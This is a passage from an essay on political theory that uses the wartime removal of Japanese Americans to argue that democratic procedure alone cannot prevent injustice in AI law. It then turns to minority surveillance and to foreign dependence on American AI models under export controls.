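Democratic procedures can also produce terrible results. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. Congress passed a law to punish anyone who disobeyed, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal by six votes to three. Elected leaders acted openly and judges reviewed their actions, but the policy was still a grave injustice. Congress did not apologise and pay compensation until 1988.

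An AI law could meet all seven conditions and still treat a minority unfairly, for instance by letting police use AI to monitor one religious group. Such a law is wrong under republican theory because it would put the group under the majority's power. Hamilton notes that Pettit values democracy because it protects people from domination. Constitutional rights and judges willing to enforce them therefore matter as much as the procedure.

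Foreigners are in an even weaker position, because the American export controls of June 2026 targeted them and most cannot vote in American elections. The best protection for a Kenyan hospital that depends on an American model might be a treaty requiring notice before a shutdown, or a second supplier in another country.
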